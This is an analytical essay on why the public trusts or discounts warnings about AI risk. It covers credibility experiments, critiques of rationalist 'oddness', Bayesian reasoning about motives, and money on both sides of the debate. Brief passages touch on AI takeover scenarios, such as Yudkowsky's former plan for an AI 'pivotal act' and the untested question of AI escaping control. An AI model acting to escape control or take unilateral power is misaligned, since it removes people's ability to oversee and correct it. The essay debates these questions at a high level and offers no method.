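Many scientists worry that the public will trust them less if they campaign. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University (2017) tested this with a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. According to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, written by a member of the team, in the summer of 2014 American adults read his biography and one of six versions of a Facebook post, which ranged from purely informative to openly political. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the 1,235 participants thought no less of him when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one specific recommendation. His credibility fell only when he called for new nuclear power plants.

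Only about 200 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a small loss. But a larger study by some of the same researchers also suggests that the proposal matters more than campaigning itself. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, showed 2,453 Americans a newspaper article by Dr Wilson about one of four dangers. In one version he only described the danger. In another he also proposed a law to warn the public about it, and in a third he proposed a law that would regulate or compel. For flu, the mild law would put up signs about hand washing, and the controversial one would require everyone to get a yearly flu shot.

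The table shows how much each proposal changed his credibility compared with the article that only described the danger. Participants rated him from 1 to 8, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Danger | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

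Proposing compulsory flu shots lowered Dr Wilson's standing by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Three of the eight proposals raised it, and none of the others clearly harmed it. Beall and colleagues found that the effects depended partly on his perceived motives, especially whether people thought he wanted to serve the public and whether they thought he wanted to persuade it. But they did not vary those motives experimentally, so people who already liked him may have credited him with better ones.

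Siding with a political party seems riskier. In 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports that reminding people of the endorsement lowered trust in the journal among Donald Trump's supporters and did little or nothing to raise it among Biden's.

If these results carry over to AI, a researcher can probably call for independent safety tests, which most Americans favour, without losing much credibility. She would risk more by calling for a treaty enforced with airstrikes. But Dr Wilson was a scientist with a conventional biography, so we can learn little from the experiments about a speaker whom the audience already finds strange.

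### The argument from oddness

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made the best-known case for discounting warnings about AI in a New York Times column, also published as Ara's *Will AI lead us to extinction* (2026). He was puzzled that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic describe the dangers of their own products as if watching a force of nature. Some people call this marketing, and others see it as a normal reaction to a frightening technology. Newport thinks the two men are more eccentric than the public realises and learned to talk this way from the rationalists.

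Newport traces the connection through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who as a teenager in the 1990s joined a group of techno-utopians called the Extropians and later came to fear the superintelligence they hoped for. Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major backer. Greg Brockman of OpenAI reportedly ran a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's texts, and Altman has said that Yudkowsky did more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI. Newport concludes that these executives' talk of a transformed world does not necessarily mean they have seen alarming evidence. Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* quotes Newport's column, which describes such talk as "representative of how Rationalists always think about A.I."

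As a check, Newport looks at people without these ties, who should also be alarmed if the alarm came from the evidence. He says China treats AI as a lower-risk technology to share and sell, and that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismisses the frightening scenarios as science fiction.

Newport (2026) also makes claims about the technology itself. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that making language models bigger will fall far short, and that the idea of AI improving itself has been around since the 1960s without anyone showing how it would work. Whether these claims are true does not depend on how odd rationalists are.

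Josh Marshall, who founded the political news site Talking Points Memo, is more hesitant. He considers the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now) a mixture of absurd ideas, and it troubles him that so many people who expect AI to kill everyone hold them. But he says this doesn't mean AI is fine. In an earlier Talking Points Memo post, *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he asks where AI researchers get their probabilities of extinction. He compares these estimates to young founders' pitches to venture capitalists, in which nobody minds if most of the bold claims turn out to be wrong.

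The essayist Venkatesh Rao has known many rationalists for almost 20 years and counts some as friends. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) describes an "EA formation" that includes effective altruism, rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. He is interested less in who belongs to it than in who has learned to think its way. He says its members are good at expressing doubt within a model, for example by lowering a probability from 80% to 60%, but much worse at doubting the model itself, such as its assumptions about what has value and which kinds of evidence count. A reader who sees the careful percentages may therefore think them more open-minded than they are.

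The best argument the three make is that people who absorbed the same assumptions from the same writings will tend to agree, so a hundred of them warning about AI is much weaker evidence than a hundred unconnected people doing so. This argument doesn't depend on odd people usually being wrong.

### How much agreement should count

In probability theory, the strength of a warning as evidence depends on how many times more likely the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose a researcher would sound the alarm 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Her warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so it triples the odds that the danger is real.

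A listener who starts by giving the danger a 5% chance has odds of 1 to 19. If five such researchers reach their views independently, the listener should multiply the odds by three five times, which gives 243 to 19, or about 93%. If four of them repeat what the fifth concluded, the odds rise only to 3 to 19, or about 14%. If all five would have sounded the alarm whether or not the danger was real, the listener should multiply the odds by one and stay at 5%.

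In Newport's account, the AI executives are close to the last case. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a similar point about gurus in 2001. If disciples would believe whatever their guru told them, true or false, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. But followers who check a claim and could have rejected it do add evidence, even if they all first heard it from the same person. Most biologists learned about evolution from similar textbooks, but their agreement is still good evidence because they test the theory in their own work.

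Newport's own account of the history suggests that the rationalists are not simply Yudkowsky's disciples. Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for superintelligence and changed his mind, and Altman and Amodei build the technology that he wants to ban. Estimates of the danger also differ too much for everyone to have accepted one man's verdict. Currier (2025) excerpts a New York Times profile in which Yudkowsky puts the chance that AI will kill the reporter at 99.5%, while Evan Hubinger's estimate was only somewhere above 10%.

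Rao could answer that these are disagreements within the model. They all expect AI to become vastly more capable than humans, but they differ over what happens next. To test that shared assumption, we need either people who reached it from a different starting point or predictions that could have failed.

Some people who warn about AI risk came from outside the rationalist scene. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades working on neural networks, and says that the progress of recent models changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass us. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who won the Turing Award in computer science, wrote a 2023 paper on extreme AI risks with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, so Newport's contrast with China is less clear-cut than he makes it. Hinton and Yao had surely heard the older arguments, so their views are not fully independent, but it is hard to believe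 that they would have warned of these risks regardless of the evidence.

The philosopher Dan Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent but thinks sceptics should take the community's record of predictions seriously. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites a 2022 tournament in which a group of forecasters with excellent general records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. Williams also says that a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the following five years has held up surprisingly well. This evidence is useful because people can check it without liking or trusting Kokotajlo. It supports the community's judgement of how fast AI will improve, but not its judgement that AI will escape control, which no past forecast has tested in the same way.

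The journalist Jesse Singal gives a blunter answer to Newport. He calls this line of reasoning the "Weirdo Argument" and says that the oddness of many safety advocates "shouldn't be used as a shortcut for discounting their claims". Singal donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people involved, which he admits may bias him. He points out that image also helps industry leaders who play down the danger. They tend to be more photogenic, better trained for television and quicker with a short answer than rationalists, and Huang's leather jacket is "extremely cool", but none of this makes Huang more likely to be right. Singal is also baffled that anyone would defer to the Chinese government on the subject.

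Singal is right about the shortcut, but his reply doesn't refute Newport's point about independence. A better objection is that Newport applies the point to only one side. Huang sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, so he would probably tell people not to worry even if the danger were real. By the same reasoning, his reassurance should count for about as little as a committed believer's alarm.

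### Insult, testimony and power

Critics bring up a speaker's character for different purposes, and its relevance depends on the purpose. Often it is just an insult. *AI 2027*, in From the New World, answers a passage about a weapon in Kokotajlo's forecast by questioning its authors' sanity. A reader could instead ask whether AI could design the weapon or would have any reason to use it, and the answers would not depend on anyone's mental health. In October 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi's *AI #189* that such attacks on anyone connected with AI safety had become the main strategy for stopping the change in opinion. He is one of the people under attack, and his own side is sometimes as harsh. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* answers Pinker's arguments but also calls his public writing on the subject dishonourable.

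A speaker's character matters when the audience has to take their word for something. Courts let lawyers question a witness's honesty, eyesight and interest in the verdict because the jury did not see the crime. Similarly, when a researcher puts the chance of human extinction at 20% and gives no reasons that outsiders can follow, listeners may ask whether she has been honest and accurate before, what she stands to gain, and whether she reached the number herself. Her hobbies and personal habits are irrelevant. Once she offers an argument they can check, they can set aside most questions about her.

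The third purpose is to decide whom to trust with power. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) argues that the public should understand the rationalist subculture because its members work at the AI companies, the institutes that study their safety and the foundations that fund much of the work. He writes at length about the community's private affairs, most of which have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. But his question of "who checks the checkers" is fair. If the people who build AI, inspect it and fund the inspections are all friends, an inspector may find it hard to report bad news.

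This concern can hold even if the warnings are true, since one can agree with a group about a danger without wanting that group alone to decide what to do about it. Rao believes the formation needs checks on its growing power, and five days after saying so he published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, which supports slowing the most advanced AI. Henry Farrell, who dislikes the metaphor of AI as a god, also judges the people separately from their influence. In Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, he calls most of the rationalists he has met decent, often unusually so, but still wants many more points of view in the debate.

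The same caution applies to everyone who asks for authority over AI, including executives who want to regulate themselves and officials who want to control the technology for their own purposes. A critic who cites the rationalists' character as a reason to leave decisions to the companies should examine the character of the people running those companies just as closely, since they would hold the power instead.

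### The quarrel over Yudkowsky

Some safety advocates also think Yudkowsky's image is a problem. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, led the first American protest in 2023 for a pause and now brings volunteers to meet members of Congress. On Shapira's podcast, she said that Yudkowsky behaves in public in ways that "alienate and damage the reputation of the cause". She felt he had betrayed her by making it harder for her to do public AI safety work.

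Liron Shapira replied that she was asking too much of the man who laid the movement's foundations. He warned that advocates who attack one another become a "circular firing squad". He also thinks attacks on advocates' character are much less effective now that dozens of members of Congress say what only fringe campaigners said in 2023.

The experiment by Bashir and colleagues supports Elmore's general worry that an off-putting activist can weaken a message that would work better from somebody else. Events in Washington give Shapira some support. Elmore said that congressional offices became far more receptive within about four days of Coxon's posts. Yudkowsky's reputation can hardly have changed in that time, so it did not keep legislators from listening once they had another reason to. It may still have delayed them, and neither Elmore nor Shapira can show what would have happened with a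 more conventional founder.

A strange or extreme figure can also make others in a movement look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found in experiments that when one faction of a movement used radical tactics, people supported its moderate faction more. They studied tactics such as property damage, which Yudkowsky has not used, so the comparison is loose. This effect would help Elmore only if a congressional aide could distinguish her group from Yudkowsky's.

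Her other complaint is that Yudkowsky planned to take over the world without asking anyone. He once hoped that his institute would build a superintelligent AI and use it for a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that would prevent anybody else from building a dangerous one. The AI would then have followed what he called coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Shapira thinks that the plan already allowed for people's consent and that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer. Elmore says there is plenty of evidence that he would not have.

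This disagreement matters regardless of how Yudkowsky comes across on television. A plan to act for everyone needs everyone's agreement in some form, and estimating what people would want under ideal conditions is a poor substitute for asking them. But he now calls for governments to stop the technology, and his old plan is no reason to think he is wrong about the danger.

### Insiders and laureates

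Advocates use favourable images too. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), a hostile account, describes the movement as collecting endorsements from scientists such as Hinton and Stephen Hawking. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender complains about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. According to the article, journalists believe people from the industry but ignore critics or label them "sceptics".

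A Nobel Prize deserves more weight than a leather jacket, because people who win one for work on neural networks nearly always know a lot about them. But Hinton's prize is weaker evidence that he can judge whether governments will react in time or whether an AI could make a pathogen that kills everybody. Marshall, following the AI critic Gary Marcus, complains that most insiders who expect extinction know very little about the fields where they imagine it starting. Prestige can't settle the matter among computer scientists either, since Yann LeCun, who disagrees with Hinton and Bengio, shared the 2018 Turing Award with them.

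Employees of AI companies have a different advantage, because they see systems and decisions that outsiders don't. Coxon could report firsthand what his colleagues believed and how carefully they worked. He also gave up shares in the company to speak out, leaving two months before they would have become his, according to Duncan. As Beall and colleagues note, people tend to trust speakers who act against their own interest. It is reasonable to think such speakers are honest, but they can still be mistaken about what AI will do by 2030.

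Marcus, as Marshall quotes him, thought Coxon's warning exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon, but he found Coxon's "firsthand perspective" on the thinking inside two leading laboratories plausible and disconcerting.

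## Accusations of hype, capture and paid influence

Coxon seems to have expected people to question his motives. When he announced his resignation, he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* quotes the line and notes that conspiracy theories about his post followed anyway. Critics had been saying for years that warnings about AI risk were advertising, a way for the biggest companies to get rules that would shut out rivals, or a campaign paid for by a few rich donors. Safety advocates in turn accuse firms and investors who would profit from weak rules of financing or spreading much of the scepticism, and both sides can point to real funding.

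### Fear as advertising and as a barrier to rivals

The theory that warnings about AI serve as marketing was circulating within weeks of the pause letter. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* collects alarming remarks by Sam Altman, including that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us", and sums up the theory as "The paranoia is the marketing." The article quotes Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times, who argued that a company selling fearsome power need not worry about scaring off customers. It also borrows Joseph Bernstein's point that people who claimed Facebook could persuade anyone of anything were unintentionally recommending it to advertisers.

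The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to safety advocates, calls Anthropic's alarm a "commercially useful version of AI Doomerism" that can help hype a reported $2 trillion stock market listing. It also alleges regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms get regulators to serve them instead of the public. Large firms can do this by supporting rules that cost every company about the same. A compliance bill of $10 million a year would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up. The Dossier expects Anthropic and its preferred outside experts to become "permanent gatekeepers" whose rules nobody else can meet. It still grants that most of the people it calls doomers are sincere.

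The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how sincere campaigners and profiteers can end up wanting the same law. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers liked the bans because they closed the legal competition for a day. Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, with safety advocates as the Baptists and company executives as the bootleggers. His account is more plausible than one in which everybody is lying. But if the safety advocates are sincere, the executives' profits are not evidence about whether the advocates are right about AI risk.

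Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes a similar charge against the people who test AI systems. It describes them as a partisan class of supposedly neutral experts who want to oversee the technology, and compares them to those who policed disinformation on social media. Its main example is METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to the article, METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the US government. Neither fact shows that METR's tests are inaccurate. People worried about capture would do better to ask who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and whether a company can dismiss one that finds a fault.

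### The money behind the warnings

Philanthropists pay for much of the work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, lists four general grants to the Future of Life Institute between 2017 and 2020, worth $626,000 in all. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum network, gave the institute a much larger gift of cryptocurrency in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, a machine-compiled reference page, values it at $665.8 million. Techdirt had described Elon Musk as by far the institute's biggest donor, with 3.5 million euros of its 4 million euro budget for 2021, but if the figure for Buterin is even roughly right, Buterin gave far more.

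Funding for the whole field is also concentrated. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, another automated compilation and so only a rough guide, attributes about 55% of AI safety funding, or some $65 million a year, to Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps donors choose projects meant to improve humanity's chances of survival, expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, not all of it for AI.

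Some critics go further and say that the donors manufacture the concern. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reports that David Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, separately suggested that certain advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaires. The groups called this an attempt to intimidate them. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleges in detail that effective altruists built Humans First, a group that recruits conservatives, as a front. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* agrees that the group brought in a conservative organiser to reach conservatives. But it also cites a 2025 Pew poll in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, a level of concern that donors' funding of an organisation does not explain.

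Safety groups spend money on elections too. In June 2026 Public First Action, a non-profit that wants stricter oversight of AI, said it had raised $80 million. Anthropic had given it $20 million and nothing since, according to a source cited in Axios's *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The non-profit passes some of its money to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on election advertising. Super PACs must name their donors, but this kind of non-profit does not have to. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated in April that at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors had reached super PACs this way. That money could not have come from Anthropic, which had barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections. Transformer, which is generally sympathetic to regulation, found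 the anonymous funding ironic because transparency is at the top of the group's policy list.

Employees of the AI companies also give directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that by the end of March 2026, Anthropic staff had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI staff had made 162 worth more than $300,000. Many of the largest OpenAI donors appeared to work on safety.

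### The money behind the other side

The super PAC Leading the Future is the best-documented source of political money against strict AI rules. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). These donors have an obvious interest in the rules. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has invested billions in AI start-ups (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). The group says it wants a single national framework that protects consumers and keeps America ahead of China. Its advertisements, which need not mention AI, focus on subjects such as immigration and the economy. The same method worked for the cryptocurrency industry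 in 2024.

The spending achieved less than its opponents feared. By mid-October 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who favoured regulation. Bores lost, but the winner then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The network had just over $20 million left, so part of the sum announced at the start may have been pledges. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and an aide to Conway said that Conway regretted giving anything. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising, but by October Hashim and Irwin thought those groups were willing to outspend Leading the Future.

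Other groups reveal less about who funds them. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that Innovation Council, which supports President Trump's AI policy, planned to spend $100 million without naming its donors. The group had also prepared web pages, later removed, that called concerns about AI safety, energy use and job losses "hoaxes".

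Build American AI is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that its marketing agency was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. Lorenz had received one of these offers herself. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of technology companies, complained that the resulting advertisements did not disclose who had funded them.

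A month earlier, a "Michael Chen" of a news site called Acutus had sent loaded questions to an employee of the advocacy group Encode. The employee passed them to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). Johnston concluded in Model Republic, The Midas Project's publication, that Chen almost certainly did not exist and that the site had no real reporters. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, calls the site's links to OpenAI circumstantial. Leading the Future said a vendor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had dropped the vendor.

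In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston also linked Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that pretended to quarrel with each other. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other posed as a doomer, and two weeks before the firebombing at Altman's home it posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". If the link is right, people working for an industry group wrote some of the violent language that others blamed on safety advocates. A complaint about the network's openness is pending or has been made, though Bloomberg (2026) reports that the super PACs deny wrongdoing.

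Techdirt, which had accused Altman of selling fear, has also questioned the motives of the other side. Andreessen and Horowitz said in 2024 that they backed Trump to protect small technology companies. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argues that they really wanted access and power.

### Who promoted the backlash

Attacks on safety advocates surged on X after Coxon resigned. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was responsible. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time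 but became much more common straight after the resignation.

Johnston concludes that much of the activity came from an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives. He names Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast, among others. He also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, as did a few people on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

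This is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest took part. It is weaker evidence that anyone coordinated them, because opponents who had never spoken to one another would also have reacted to the same news at the same time. Searching for accounts that promote an argument also can't show how far it would have spread without them. A similar search among the accounts that praised Coxon would probably find many people whose salaries come from safety donors. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism too.

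Johnston's own publication has such donors. He founded and directs The Midas Project, which told prospective funders in its first year that its money came mainly from individuals and that its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to The Midas Project* dates the grant to 2024 and gives its source as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk. The group says it takes no direct corporate money from the industries it monitors, nor any from their leaders. Tallinn's grant is a reason to check how Johnston classified the posts, but not a reason to doubt that the posts and the accounts' employers exist.

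### How well accusations of bias work

An ad hominem argument attacks a claim by criticising the person who makes it. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared several such attacks with criticism of the evidence. Participants read 24 scientific claims, half of them there only to disguise the study's purpose. In one, a Dr Martinez had found that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also read one sentence of criticism, for instance that he had not used a control group, or that he had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years. Everyone rated the claim on a six-point scale and was told to judge whether it was true, not what they thought of the scientist.

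The table shows how far each kind of criticism lowered the ratings, first among 439 students and then among 199 American adults.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in earlier research | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
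| The scientist's university had low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Other researchers thought the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The first four criticisms all lowered belief, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The last two had no clear effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to do more damage than a conflict of interest, but it did not. They suggest that people care more about a scientist's honesty and intentions than about competence. If so, accusing an AI researcher of being paid for her views should hurt her case more than questioning her competence.

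The effect would probably be smaller in the debate about AI. Barnes and colleagues chose or invented subjects that participants would not know, and nobody answered the criticism, whereas people have already heard a good deal about AI and hear accusations of bias against both sides. It is also unclear whether participants overreacted. Dr Martinez's word was their only reason to believe the claim about the foot powder, so it was sensible to become less confident once they had reason to trust him less. But Barnes and colleagues did not measure what people believed before they read the claim, so we can't tell whether participants merely stopped trusting him or came to think the claim less likely than if he had never made it.

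### What a motive proves

Bayes' rule, the formula behind the earlier example of five researchers who sound the alarm, shows why that difference matters. Suppose that a listener starts by giving the danger from AI a 10% chance of being real. A company then warns about it. Because warnings may help the company, she thinks it would issue one with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. Her new estimate is the chance that the danger is real and the company warns, divided by the total chance that it warns:

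(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

The table does the same for an employee who resigns in protest, again starting from 10%. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, including those in the text below.

| What the listener sees | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 14% |
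| An employee resigns | 0.3 | 0.05 | 40% |
| An employee resigns whose circle already believed in the danger | 0.3 | 0.15 | about 18% |

The resignation is much stronger evidence than the company's warning, though less likely, because few employees would give up a good job if there were no danger. It is weaker evidence in the third row, which allows for the shared subculture Newport describes, whose members might resign over the danger even if they were all mistaken. The engineer Bryan Cantrill made a similar suggestion in the title of his reply to Coxon, "The contagion of fear" (linked in Willison 2026).

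In each case the listener's belief goes up, though sometimes only a little. A motive to warn weakens the warning as evidence of danger but doesn't turn it into evidence of safety. The warning should lower her estimate only if the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, and a desire for profit gives no reason to think so. The motive also makes silence stronger evidence that there is no danger. If a company that gains from warnings would stay silent with probability 0.1 when the danger is real and 0.4 when it is not, its silence should lower her estimate from 10% to below 3%.

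The same calculation applies to investors who say there is nothing to fear from AI. If an investor would say this with probability 0.9 when AI is safe and 0.8 when it is dangerous, a listener who thought there was a 10% chance that AI is dangerous should lower her estimate to about 9% after hearing him. His financial stake is a good reason to ignore him, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

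### Do the companies behave as the theories predict?

If talk of extinction were marketing, AI companies should welcome it from their employees. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that they discourage it, citing pressure on current staff to keep quiet and the resignations of worried employees who want to talk. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then abandoned the practice. Not all employees keep quiet, however, and according to Johnston more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories publicly endorsed pacing in July 2026.

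A defender of the marketing theory could reply that a company wants to choose which warnings people hear. It gains if customers think its product is immensely powerful and its managers are careful, but not if they think the managers have lost control. Altman's remark, quoted by Techdirt, that "people should be happy that we are a little bit scared of this" fits this version of the theory well, but Coxon's charge that the companies were gambling with people's lives does not. Obsolete adds that if the industry could buy a post more than 100 million views in a day, it would have a better image.

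Some of the warnings also came before there was much to sell. Techdirt itself cites a story from 2016, six years before ChatGPT, in which Altman said AI attacking humanity was a popular subject when his friends got drunk. He may have been trying to attract researchers and donors to the new OpenAI, but he wasn't advertising a product to customers. The marketing theory better explains why a chief executive might repeat a warning in an interview than where the warning came from.

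It is hard to measure how much AI companies gain from warning about the power of AI, because they usually do so while demonstrating what their latest systems can do, and investors may be responding only to the demonstrations. AI's unpopularity with voters doesn't show that the warnings fail to help the companies, since a business deciding whether to buy Claude may be impressed by the same statement that alarms a voter.

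The capture theory doesn't easily explain why the leading companies disagree. If strict rules would protect them all from competition, they should all want such rules, but Anthropic paid for a campaign for stricter oversight while OpenAI's president helped to fund the opposing group, Leading the Future. OpenAI says it is not responsible for the group. Each company could still be seeking an advantage. A company that wants fewer obligations would benefit from a single national law that overrides stricter state laws, while a company that already does much of what strict safety rules require would benefit from those rules.

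The way to judge an accusation of regulatory capture is to look at whom the rule would burden. California's law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it does little to keep start-ups out. Dario Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier is harder to judge. A limit on the most capable systems would first affect the companies that have them, but if it also stopped smaller rivals from catching up, it would protect the leaders.

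## Group loyalty and political party

Some people will judge Amodei's proposal by its effects, such as whom it would burden, but many others will judge it by who supports it, because they want to know what people like themselves think. A person's social identity is the part of how she sees herself that comes from belonging to a group, such as a party, a church or a profession. Once an opinion becomes part of that identity, she has reasons to keep it that are unrelated to whether it is true. This has happened to many Americans' opinions about climate change, and it could happen to their opinions about AI.

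### How an issue becomes a badge

Few people have a settled view of a new issue. When a senator or television host takes a side, perhaps because of donors or a rivalry, followers learn which side is theirs. Political scientists call this signal an elite cue. Most followers never study the issue, and borrowing an opinion from someone who shares their values is often sensible. Deborah Guber writes in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) that people instinctively use such shortcuts on subjects like climate, where the science is beyond most voters, but that the cues are often unreliable.

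After a while most of a follower's friends hold the same opinion, and stating it shows that she is one of them. Changing her mind would then put her standing with them at risk. Politicians face a similar risk if they break with their party, so fewer of them do, and voters get even clearer cues.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, imagine two people who disagree with their colleagues about climate change. One works at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City and worries aloud about it. The other teaches English in Boston and tells her colleagues that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Colleagues might start to avoid both of them. Neither person's beliefs can noticeably affect the climate, so each has more to lose by disagreeing with colleagues than by being wrong. But if millions of people form their beliefs this way, the country may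 fail to deal with a danger that threatens them all.

### Party against policy

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested how far students with strong political views would follow their party. In the first of four experiments, 72 liberals and conservatives read what looked like a newspaper report about a state welfare plan, supposedly for a memory test. Some read about a plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance and help with housing and tuition. Others read about a plan that paid $250 a month for at most 18 months, with partial insurance and little else. The first plan was more generous than any real programme at the time, and the second was harsher. For each plan, some reports said that 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported it, and others said the reverse.

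The table shows the students' average support, from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Plan and the party supporting it | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals liked a harsh welfare plan when Democrats backed it, and conservatives liked a generous one when Republicans did. The second experiment had 54 liberal participants. Those who read nothing about the parties' positions preferred the generous plan (4.75, against 3.31 for the harsh one). Those who learned the parties' positions preferred a harsh plan backed by Democrats (5.00) to a generous one backed by Republicans (3.20). Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as other students did.

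In the two-route model of persuasion, people rely on cues mainly when they are not thinking hard. Cohen's third experiment, on conservatives, does not fit this model well. Students who knew the parties' positions said they had read just as closely as the others, and they remembered about as many details, but their preference still reversed. Cohen thinks that a party's endorsement changes what people take a policy to be. A Republican who hears that his party supports a job training scheme may see it as teaching skills, when he would otherwise have seen it as giving money away. The fourth experiment supported this explanation, although in the third, the cue did not make students' written thoughts more favourable.

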